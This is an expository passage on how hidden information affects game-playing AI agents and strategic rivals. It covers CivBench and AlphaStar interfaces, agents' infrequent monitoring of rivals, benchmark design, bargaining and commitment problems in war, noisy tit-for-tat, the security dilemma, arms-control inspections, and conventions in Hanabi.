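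Designers can also give the agent totals for things the fog hides. In a sample report from Andrews and colleagues, the agent's civilization has a military strength of 156, while neighbouring Babylon has a strength of 245 and six cities, four of them in the fog. The agent therefore knows that Babylon is much stronger and that most of its cities are out of sight, but not where Babylon's army is or whom it might attack.

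The same report also lists reasons for Babylon's friendly attitude, such as a diplomatic delegation and a shared liking for strong armies. This is more than players usually learn about a rival's disposition, and it is possible because the rivals are the game's built-in opponents. But knowing a rival's attitude isn't enough to know its plans, since a rival can be friendly to everyone and still be about to win.

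What an agent can infer also depends on how the interface describes tiles the agent can't see. Suppose an army stands on a certain tile with probability 20%, and the tile is in fog half the time. If the interface lists only visible units and shows no army there, the tile could be either in fog or visible and empty, and the probability that an army is there falls to 11%. If the interface also marks fogged tiles, the agent can tell the two cases apart. The probability stays at 20% when the tile is in fog and drops to zero when it is visible and empty. CivBench marks fogged tiles "[fog]" for this reason.

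The interface also determines the form of the information. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a related game through two interfaces, one giving arrays of numbers to learning agents and the other giving text to language models. Text leaves more room for emphasis. CivBench puts exclamation marks beside a much stronger rival and lists enemy units near the agent's own. These flags help when the designer has anticipated the danger, but they may draw attention away from unflagged dangers. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of wording may affect how agents play, but they haven't tested how much.

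### AlphaStar and the camera

A designer can show an agent the whole visible map at once or make it choose where to look. DeepMind compared the two in StarCraft II. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the agent beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Fog still hid enemy units outside the agent's sight, but it received the details of every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. A human player sees that much detail only for the part of the map on screen.

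The professionals had to manage what DeepMind calls an "economy of attention" by choosing where to point the camera, while AlphaStar used a whole-map interface and didn't have to choose. After the matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against the same pool of opponents, one with the whole-map interface and one that had to move a camera and could see details only on screen. The camera agent became almost as strong as the whole-map agent on DeepMind's internal rating scale. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better strategic decisions rather than its wider view.

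MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in an exhibition match. The prototype had trained for only seven days, while the league that produced the earlier agents had run for fourteen, so the result doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) later found a larger disadvantage from using a camera. It compared agents that had only imitated human games, before any reinforcement learning. Against the game's built-in "elite" opponent, the agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the agent with one won 87%.

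The two comparisons are compatible. Their results may differ because an agent can learn where to look by playing many games, so the camera hinders a well-trained agent less than a beginner. But the tests also used different opponents and measures, and a single built-in opponent is easy to beat.

According to Vinyals and colleagues, the version of AlphaStar that reached grandmaster level received a list of all visible units, with some details missing for enemy units outside the camera's view. Moving the camera counted as an action, and AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, so looking around presumably left it fewer actions for fighting. However, it could target places off screen more accurately than a person can. A professional player approved these conditions, though Vinyals and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

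A human and an agent with the same camera view would still receive different observations. In Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar never got information that a human camera view couldn't provide in principle, but that its perception was still different because "it sees numbers". For example, AlphaStar gets a list of the enemy soldiers in a crowd, while a person who glances at the crowd has to estimate its size.

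### CivBench: information on request

A language-model player in CivBench plays Civilization VI without a screen, using 76 tools, 27 of which return information about the game. Software queries the game for each request and turns the result into text by fixed rules, so the same request in the same situation always gets the same answer. To see part of the map, the agent names a tile and a radius of up to four. Each request covers at most 61 of the map's roughly 4,000 tiles, so the agent would need at least 66 requests to read the whole map.

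The agent gets some information without requesting it. According to Glama, the tool that ends a turn also reports damaged units, finished buildings and threats near the player's cities, which gives the agent some protection against an attack on them. But the agent learns about a rival's progress towards victory only by using a separate tool. A single call to it returns every civilization's progress towards all six kinds of victory.

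Andrews and colleagues gave every model a playbook of more than 200 lines that explained this. It includes the warning "You only know what you explicitly query" and a recommendation to make three checks every 20 turns: diplomacy, progress towards victory and the spread of religions. In April 2026, four models played 23 complete games against the built-in opponents and won three, all by science.

The models made few of these checks. Andrews and colleagues measured this with the *proactive monitoring rate*:

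$$\text{PMR} = \frac{\text{calls that monitor the wider strategic situation}}{\text{all calls except routine ones such as ending the turn}}$$

The rate was between 0.96% and 2.13%, depending on the model. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because in a 300-turn game with 4,000 calls, an agent that made the three recommended checks exactly on schedule would use only 45 calls for them, or about 1.1%. The time between checks is better evidence. The models looked at progress towards victory once every 30 to 75 turns instead of the recommended 20. They averaged 3.7 to 10 of these checks per game, depending on the model, while the recommended schedule would give 15 in 300 turns.

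In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. Andrews and colleagues counted the defeats in which the agent made no check during those last 20 turns:

| Model | Games played | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
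| All models | 23 | 8 of 20 |

The abstract of an earlier version of *CivBench* (2026), dated September, gives 7 missed warnings instead of 8. Either number is roughly what to expect from agents that check rarely and don't become more watchful as the end approaches. An agent that checks every 30 turns, regardless of events, has a 33% chance of not checking during a given 20-turn period, and one that checks every 75 turns has a 73% chance. The models missed 40%. Andrews and colleagues also found that the monitoring rate didn't rise late in the game.

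Agents sometimes planned to look and then didn't. Andrews and colleagues compared 142 plans from the agents' diaries with what the agents did over the next ten turns. With half credit for partly completed plans, the models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. One of the plans an agent failed to carry out was "Check victory progress". An agent may have good reasons to drop a plan to build something, since the situation can change, but it is harder to see why it would drop a check that takes a single call.

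### France and the two nuclear devices

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by Wilkinson, who built the tools, describes one game. By the middle of it, the agent had a large trade network, alliances on every border and a good chance of a diplomatic victory. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, French culture was spreading to every city on the map. In Civilization VI, a player can win by culture if it attracts enough tourists from other civilizations.

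By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way left to stop France. Its countermeasures failed, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed the French city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

The agent could have seen the danger without guessing France's intentions. The fog didn't hide tourism figures, which the tool for checking progress towards victory includes for every civilization, and a rising total is a threat whether or not France is aiming for a cultural victory. Checking the figures earlier would have given the agent more time, but that might not have been enough, because Wilkinson also reports that the tools it tried to use against France didn't work.

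He calls the problem the "sensorium effect", after an old word for all the senses together. A person playing the game notices movement on the small overview map or a notification at the edge of the screen without deciding to look, but the agent receives only what it requests or what a tool happens to report. In another of his games, the agent played India and built a strong scientific economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. That agent had tools to track religion and instructions to use them.

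The comparison with people is plausible but unmeasured here. People also overlook things on a crowded screen, and Andrews and colleagues didn't have anyone play using the same text tools.

### Would alerts have helped?

The obvious remedy is for the interface to send the agent its rivals' progress every 20 turns, or whenever a rival comes close to winning. Andrews and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, so it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from the agent having to ask. An agent might receive the warning and ignore it, as it ignored parts of the playbook.

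There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Twenty-three games are too few to rank the models, and each game cost between $31 and $229 in model fees. All the agents had the same playbook, so their behaviour partly reflects how well they follow long instructions. Most importantly, in 12 of the 20 defeats the agents did check during the last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more monitoring would have won any of these games.

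An alert also depends on the designer knowing in advance what will matter. A designer can easily define one for a rival that is close to one of the six official victories. An alert for a rival that is quietly preparing to break an alliance would be much harder to write, because the designer would have to decide which moves count as signs of betrayal, making the same guesses about intentions that the agent would otherwise have to make.

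### Briefings in Civilization V

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, uses an interface much closer to the one Andrews and colleagues didn't test. Language models play Civilization V, and each receives a written report every turn without asking for it. The report covers progress towards victory, the other players, cities, military conditions and recent events. The model chooses a broad strategy, and the game's built-in AI moves the units.

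Chen and colleagues compared two versions of this interface that used the same underlying data. "Simple" players read the standard report. "Briefed" players read briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy, which a cheaper and weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote from the report's detailed sections. They also saw a summary of the game and could tell the briefing model what to focus on.

The effect depended on who was reading:

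| Player | Rating with the standard report | Rating with briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

The built-in AI is rated 1500 on this scale, so the briefings raised Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 to about its level and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to well below it. A gap of 99 Elo points is large.

A likely explanation is that a briefing saves the model work but loses detail. A model that copes badly with long reports gains more than it loses, while a model that could have found the important details itself now depends on a weaker model to notice them. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and the briefings changed several things at once, including the text's length, its arrangement and who selected its contents. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also less certain than the others because the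 budget may not have allowed enough games for its rating to settle.

The briefings changed which goals the models pursued as well as how well they played. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory with the standard report and 78% with briefings. DeepSeek-V3.2 increased its time on a diplomatic victory from 27% to 47%. This matters for predicting a language-model rival because the same model may pursue different goals if its interface describes the same game differently, and its opponents can't see that interface.

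Models that received the information every turn still didn't change course quickly. Most switched to pursuing a different kind of victory two to six times per game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was already low. The built-in AI switched about 20 times. More switching isn't always better, and the two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an agent can receive regular reports on its rivals and still react late.

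### Tests that agents can pass without looking

A game can hide much from its players without testing whether they can infer what is hidden. The best-known case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) designed as a standard test for teams of agents under partial observability. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against StarCraft II's built-in AI and sees only what is near that unit. Researchers used SMAC widely for several years.

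*SMACv2* (2022) then reported that a policy given only the current time step, and nothing about the battle, won a substantial share of its games in many SMAC scenarios. Such a policy follows a fixed schedule of actions. It might have a unit retreat for the first five steps and then fire to the left, wherever the enemy is. This can work if the battles start in much the same way each time and the opponent responds predictably.

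One can measure how much a test rewards looking by comparing two kinds of policy:

$$\Delta \;=\; \max_{\pi(a \mid h)} \mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \max_{\pi(a \mid t)} \mathbb{E}[r]$$

The first policy can use the agent's full record $h$ of observations and actions, and the second can use only the clock $t$. The difference $\Delta$ is the value of information, as defined earlier, for everything the agent sees during the game. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the test doesn't require observation, no matter how much of the game is hidden.

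SMACv2, the replacement test, generates new scenarios automatically, so agents are evaluated in situations they never saw in training. They can no longer rely on a memorised sequence of actions and have to respond to what they observe. But what they observe may be all they need, in which case they don't have to infer anything. SMACv2 therefore includes a separate version, the extended partial observability challenge, to make sure that agents lack information they need.

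*Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) takes the near-perfect scores of later programs on the original SMAC as a sign that the benchmark had too little randomness and hidden information. High scores alone are weak evidence for this, since agents that were very good at inference would also score well. The success of a policy that received no observations is much stronger evidence.

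The same kind of control could show whether a game tests knowledge of rivals. One could remove only the information an agent normally receives about its rivals and see how much worse it plays. Chen and colleagues included a cruder baseline, a player that picks technologies and policies at random and keeps the defaults for its other strategic settings. Its rating was 1339, below every language model, so strategic choices clearly matter in their benchmark. But that player's choices don't depend on its own situation or its rivals', so the gap doesn't show how much the language models gained from watching the other players.

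## How hidden information affects cooperation and conflict

In one-on-one Generals.io and Fog of War chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the two have nothing to negotiate. In many other strategy games, two players can both end up worse off by fighting. Two neighbours in Civilization VI who fight a long war over a strip of land may both fall behind a third player, when they might have done better to divide the land and keep their armies. In such games, hidden information can lead to this kind of war or break up cooperation that was helping both sides.

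### A bargain that fails

Political scientists have worked out much of the theory for states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, both sides would have been better off agreeing to its outcome beforehand, however the war ends. To explain war between rational leaders, one therefore has to show what stopped them from making a deal.

Suppose a player and a rival both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, the player wins it with probability $p$, and the war costs the player $c_A$ and the rival $c_B$. The player expects $p - c_A$ from war and the rival expects $1 - p - c_B$. Both prefer a peaceful split that gives the player a share $x$ if

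$$p - c_A \;<\; x \;<\; p + c_B$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war is costly, the sides can divide the prize, and neither side likes risk for its own sake.

Hidden strength can keep the two sides from finding a split in this range. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and the rival would win with probability 0.3 if it is weak or 0.6 if it is strong. Both are equally likely, and only the rival knows which is true. The player makes one offer, and the rival accepts it or fights. A weak rival expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.5, so each accepts an offer of at least that much:

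| Player's offer | Player's result against a weak rival | Player's result against a strong rival | Player's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3, after a war | 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.2 if weak, 0.5 if strong (strength visible) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0% |

Under fog, the player does best by offering 0.2, although this leads to war half the time. It would offer a strong rival 0.5 to avoid war, but it can't tell strong rivals from weak ones, so it would have to offer 0.5 to both.

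The fog lowers only the player's average, from 0.65 to 0.55. The rival gets 0.2 if weak and 0.5 if strong, with or without fog. A perfect scout would therefore raise the player's average by 0.1, and the rival would gain nothing by letting the scout in.

The gamble is worthwhile only if war reduces each side's payoff by less than 0.15. Above that, the player would make the offer that both kinds of rival accept, and there would be no war. With the original reduction of 0.1, the player would also make that offer if it thought the rival had less than a 40% chance of being weak. A weak rival would then get 0.5 instead of 0.2, so it would benefit from the player's uncertainty.

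### Why the rival can't just say how strong it is

A strong rival could try to prevent the war by announcing its strength. But a weak rival would make the same announcement, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0.2 if the player believed the claim. The player therefore has no reason to believe either rival. The player could believe a rival that admitted to being weak, but a weak rival gains nothing by admitting this.

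Fearon proves a more general version. He lets the rival say anything it likes, without penalty, before the player makes its offer. If the player doesn't choose its offer at random, it makes the same offer whatever the rival says, so the talk doesn't change the chance of war. To see why, suppose two announcements led to different offers. Any rival willing to accept the lower offer would switch to the announcement that brought the higher one. Only rivals that would reject the lower offer would still make the announcement that led to it, so that offer would always lead to war, and the player would do better to change it.

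A costly signal, like destroying the bridge in the earlier border example, can be more convincing than words. But Fearon points out that such signals often work by creating a real risk of war. A leader who mobilises an army, for example, may be unable to back down without losing face. Leaders who are less willing to fight have more to fear from that risk, so mobilising is evidence of willingness to fight, but it can also start the war the leader was trying to avoid.

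Fearon's historical examples include the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

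A side that is stronger than it looks may also be unable to prove it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. But Russia had no reason to trust Japanese statements about the quality of Japan's troops, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

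Fearon doubts, however, that secrets about military strength cause many wars. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should conclude that the opponent is probably stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing this in an international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may stem more from the limits of people's reasoning than from secrets. The bargaining problem arises whether a rival hides its strength or its willingness to bear the costs of war, because both affect what it will accept.

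### When both sides can see everything

Visibility would prevent the wars in the bargaining example, but Fearon identifies another cause of war that visibility doesn't remove. Two sides can agree on who is stronger and what each wants, and still fight because one can't commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose a castle gives its owner 1 point each turn, and each player values a point next turn at 90% of a point now. Owning the castle forever is then worth 10 points. A war settles ownership for good, and each side loses 1 point by fighting it. Both players can see that the rival has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 60% chance from next turn on, because it has reinforcements on the way.

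If the player attacks now, it expects $0.7 \times 10 - 1 = 6$ points. If it waits, the rival will soon be strong enough to leave the player no more than it could get by fighting at that point, which is $0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3$ points, worth 2.7 today. Even if the rival gave up everything the castle produced this turn, the player would get only 3.7 points in total, so it attacks.

The rival expects only 2 points from this war, so both sides would prefer a permanent division worth 7 to the player and 3 to the rival. The rival would promise this, but nothing would stop it from demanding more next turn. The player can foresee this without doubting the rival's character. Software that enforced the treaty would solve the problem, as would a way for the rival to send its reinforcements home permanently.

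Commitment can also fail if attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Each side then expects a surprise attack to be worth 55% of the prize, and no division can give both of them that much. Fearon thinks this rarely causes a war by itself. Even in 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he finds no evidence that they reasoned this way. But such an advantage narrows the range of stable deals, so mistakes about strength or resolve become more dangerous.

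### Cooperation with unreliable observations

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes enforce a deal themselves by threatening to retaliate. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, does this by copying the other player's last move, so it relies on seeing that move correctly. Under *imperfect monitoring*, each side sees the other's past actions only partly or with errors. For example, a neighbour's army that chases a third player's scout across the border might look like an invasion.

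Suppose two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, and each misreads the other's move with probability $\varepsilon$. A player cooperates next time if the other cooperated and it saw this correctly, or if the other defected and it misread the move. If $x_t$ is the chance that a player cooperates after $t$ rounds, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_t + \varepsilon\,(1-x_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-2\varepsilon)^t$$

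With any nonzero error rate, however small, the second term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players cooperate only half the time. A lower error rate only delays this. With 5% errors, cooperation falls to 67% after ten rounds and 56% after twenty. With 1% errors, it takes a hundred rounds to fall to 57%.

A single misreading can start a feud. If one player wrongly thinks the other has defected, it defects in the next round. The other retaliates a round later, when the first is cooperating again, and they continue to alternate defecting. Another misreading may end the feud or make both players defect at once. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common. With the earlier payoffs of 3 each when both cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its rival, each player averages 2.25 instead of 3.

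Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that even the smallest amount of noise has this drastic effect, and proposed adding some unconditional generosity. Suppose a player forgives an apparent defection with probability $g$ and cooperates anyway. It then defects only when it sees a defection and doesn't forgive it. If $d$ is how often each player defects in the long run,

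$$d = (1-g)\big[\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{(1-g)\,\varepsilon}{1-(1-g)(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

The square brackets contain the chance of seeing a defection, real or not. With 5% errors and forgiveness of one apparent defection in three, $d$ is about 8%, so the players cooperate about 92% of the time and average 2.91 points each. Frozen Evolution, a book on evolutionary biology, describes a similar strategy from 1992 called "Generous Tit for Tat", which forgives 30% of the time.

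Forgiveness also gives an exploiter something to gain. With 5% errors, different rivals would earn these averages per round against a forgiving player:

| Share of apparent defections forgiven | Cooperation between two such players | Rival always cooperates | Rival always defects | Rival alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.85 | 1.20 | 2.48 |
| One in four | 88% | 2.89 | 2.15 | 2.86 |
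| One in three | 92% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.98 |
| One in two | 95% | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.24 |

If the player forgives one defection in three, a rival that always defects earns less than one that always cooperates. But a rival that defects every other round earns slightly more than either, and leaves the forgiving player with only 2.15. With these payoffs and errors, the player can safely forgive up to about 27% of apparent defections. Molander's conclusion that a player can be generous without being exploited therefore depends on how often the player forgives.

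A player might instead try to judge whether each apparent defection was real. If a partner truly defects in 1% of rounds and the player misreads 5% of moves, only about 16% of apparent defections are real. But if the player excused every apparent defection for this reason, the partner could defect safely and might start doing so much more often.

If both players saw the same faulty report, the player whose move looked like a defection would know how it looked and could accept one round of retaliation without hitting back. Contrite tit-for-tat works roughly this way. But under fog, each player has its own view of events, so the retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack to the player who receives it.

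### Defences that look like threats

An accurate observation can also cause a feud if it fits two intentions. Troops at a border, for example, could be there to defend it or to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to threaten them.

Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that Germany faced no similar danger, because a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct, because the British navy could still seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

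Jervis compares the choice between arming and holding back to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side most prefers that neither arms. Its next choice is to be the only one armed, then for both to arm, and the worst outcome is to be the only one unarmed. Suppose these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 0. If the other side holds back with probability $q$, holding back is better when

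$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means $q$ must be above two-thirds. If being the only one unarmed is worth −6 instead of 0, $q$ must be above 89%. Both sides still want the same outcome, but they now need much more confidence in each other to reach it.

In the earlier border example, seeing troops raised the probability that a neighbour was aggressive to 27%. If a defensive neighbour were sure to hold back, the player would hold back before seeing the troops and arm after seeing them. But the neighbour can also see the player's troops. If it arms out of fear, the player's worry turns out to be justified, even though neither side wanted to attack.

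According to Jervis, fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate more uncertainty about other states' intentions than Austria could. As an island, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in serious danger by then, so it claimed the right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs.

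Decision makers can also overlook the peaceful option. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It favoured building, after comparing what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built. Jervis points out that it never mentioned that neither might build.

How dangerous the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones:

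| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look different** | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming others | States can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors are still dangerous |
| **Preparations look the same** | States may alarm one another but can still be fairly secure | The most dangerous case: states have to prepare to attack in order to feel safe |

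Generals.io belongs in the bottom row because every unit can attack or defend. In a game with walls or immobile guns, a player can strengthen its defences without giving its neighbours the same reason to worry.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a strong defensive advantage makes it harder for states to show peaceful motives. If defence is so effective that everyone builds it, a neighbour's wall reveals little about what the neighbour wants. A state then has to make large concessions to prove it is peaceful. According to Montgomery, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

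Fearon objects that the security dilemma doesn't explain why two frightened states don't make a deal. He argues that if both prefer peace, they should be able to settle a stag hunt by talking. But in Jervis's ranking, a state that is about to arm still prefers the other side to be unarmed. It would therefore make the same promise to hold back as a peaceful state, so talk may not be enough. Jervis also points out that a state that is content today may have different leaders later, which is close to Fearon's commitment problem.

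### When it is dangerous to be seen

A player might ease a rival's fear of attack by revealing what it has hidden, but this can show the rival more than whether an attack is coming. Suppose a player in a Generals.io game with several opponents lifts the fog from all its land to prove to one neighbour that it isn't gathering an army. The neighbour would also see where the player's general is, and could use that to attack.

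*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the transparency–security trade-off. In the model, one state could secretly arm, and another wants to check that it doesn't. The first state decides whether to allow inspections. A deal is possible only if inspections reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack.

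In simplified notation, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

$$\delta\,\big[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\big]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a turn, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt if it hasn't succeeded yet. $S$ is the combined benefit of the deal, the most a cheater could lose. $G$ is what the cheater gains from being armed rather than caught, $k$ is the payoff given up by trying to arm, and $\delta$ is how much the next turn counts compared with this one.

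With $S=1$, $G=3$, $k=0.05$ and $\delta=0.9$, the inspecting side must detect at least 16% of unfinished attempts if arming has a 10% chance of success each turn, and at least 43% if it has a 20% chance. Faster weapons programmes therefore need more intrusive inspections, which may reveal other secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They conclude that states fail to reach a deal because the inspecting side might exploit what it learns.

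Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the office in charge of hiding them also protected Saddam Hussein. Full inspections would have covered this office and his palaces while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of these places, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

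The officials made the same kind of mistake as someone who treats all border troops as evidence of aggression. Iraq had a strong reason to refuse full inspections whether or not it had weapons, so its refusal was weak evidence that it did. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off, full inspections would have reassured the United States and avoided the 2003 war. This claim is much harder to establish because it assumes that the United States would have accepted a disarmed Iraq with Saddam still in power.

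States also hide weakness from their allies. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown that some of its military stocks were at "a dangerously low level". Germany might have learned of this weakness, but so would France, which relied on a British promise of protection. The same powers did manage to limit large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspections.

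A proposal for openness can favour the side with less to hide. During the Cold War, President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the plan promised the United States a large gain in intelligence at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's relative weakness.

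Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without exposing other secrets by observing less. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. They later realised that the United States couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. Under a later plan, inspectors would have access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

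The scoreboard in Generals.io similarly lets a player check whether a rival is growing stronger, but it doesn't show where to attack or whether the rival's army is near the border.

Coe and Vaynman's three cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty about domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can even make arms control possible.

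### Hanabi and the need for conventions

Hidden information can also hinder players who share the same goal. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player discards a card, tries to add one to a stack, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Hints are limited, and the highest possible score is 25.

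Nobody in Hanabi has a reason to lie, so Fearon's problem of unreliable announcements doesn't arise. But there are too few hints to describe every card, so good teams read more into a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points to a red card, the hint may mean "play this now" or "keep this for later", and the players need a shared convention to know which.

Suppose a player thinks a card has a 30% chance of being playable, and a teammate then points to it. What the hint means depends on the teammate's habits:

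| Teammate's habit | Chance of pointing to a playable card | Chance of pointing to an unplayable card | Chance that the card is playable after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points mainly to cards to play | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Chooses hints at random | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Points mainly to cards to keep | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The table leaves out what the hinted colour itself reveals. A player would use the same calculation to infer a rival's goal from its moves.

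Programs that learn by self-play develop their own conventions, because both partners are copies of the same program. These conventions can be arbitrary. In one training run, a program might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", and in another it might learn something else. Two programs that each score almost perfectly with copies of themselves can therefore do very badly together.

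In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed *other-play*, which prevents a program from relying on arbitrary labels. In each training game, the method gives one partner a randomly relabelled version of the game, for example with red and blue swapped. The program looks for the policy that does best on average across these relabellings:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi,\ \phi(\pi))\,\big]$$

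Here $J$ is the team's expected score, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 for matching on any of the first nine, 0.9 for matching on the tenth, and 0 otherwise. A program trained by self-play settles on an arbitrary one of the first nine levers, so two programs trained separately would match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers, so a program can't count on its partner choosing the same one. It learns to pull the tenth and scores 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

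Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. In Hanabi, the colours can be swapped with one another, but not with the numbers. One program could learn that colour hints mean "play" and number hints mean "keep", while another learned the reverse. Both conventions work however the colours are swapped, so other-play removes neither, and the two programs could still misinterpret each other's hints.

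*Off-belief learning*, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, deals with this by having a program interpret past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, usually random play, so a hint conveys only its literal information about the cards. The program then learns the best way to play from that point on, assuming that its partner will also play well.

In theory, this gives the program one definite policy to learn instead of many equally good conventions, so separately trained programs should play in much the same way. Purely literal hints leave out useful information, but the method can add some of it back in stages. A second program interprets past moves as if the first one had made them, a third does the same with the second, and so on. Conventions therefore develop in a fixed order, starting from the literal meaning of the hints. Both methods greatly improved how well separately trained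 programs played two-player Hanabi together. An unfamiliar partner who learned another way may still use different conventions.

For teams made up of copies of one program, Hanabi scores are now close to the maximum. Sokota and colleagues applied the training and search methods behind their Stratego program, Ataraxos, and set records for every number of players. With every player using search, the teams achieved these results over 10,000 games each:

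| Players | Average score out of 25 | Games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58.1% |

The average score rose with each extra player who used search, and the gains were largest in the bigger teams. But all the teammates came from the same training, so these results don't measure how well Ataraxos would play with an unfamiliar partner.

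In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, two players called peasants cooperate against a third, the landlord. The peasants can signal to each other only through the cards they play, which the landlord also sees, so a convention that reveals too much to a partner can also help the landlord. Ataraxos beat the strongest earlier program by an average of about 0.2 points per deal over 10,000 deals, playing each deal once as the landlord and once as the peasants. The peasants were again copies of the same program.

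## What experiments with AI players show about cooperation and conflict

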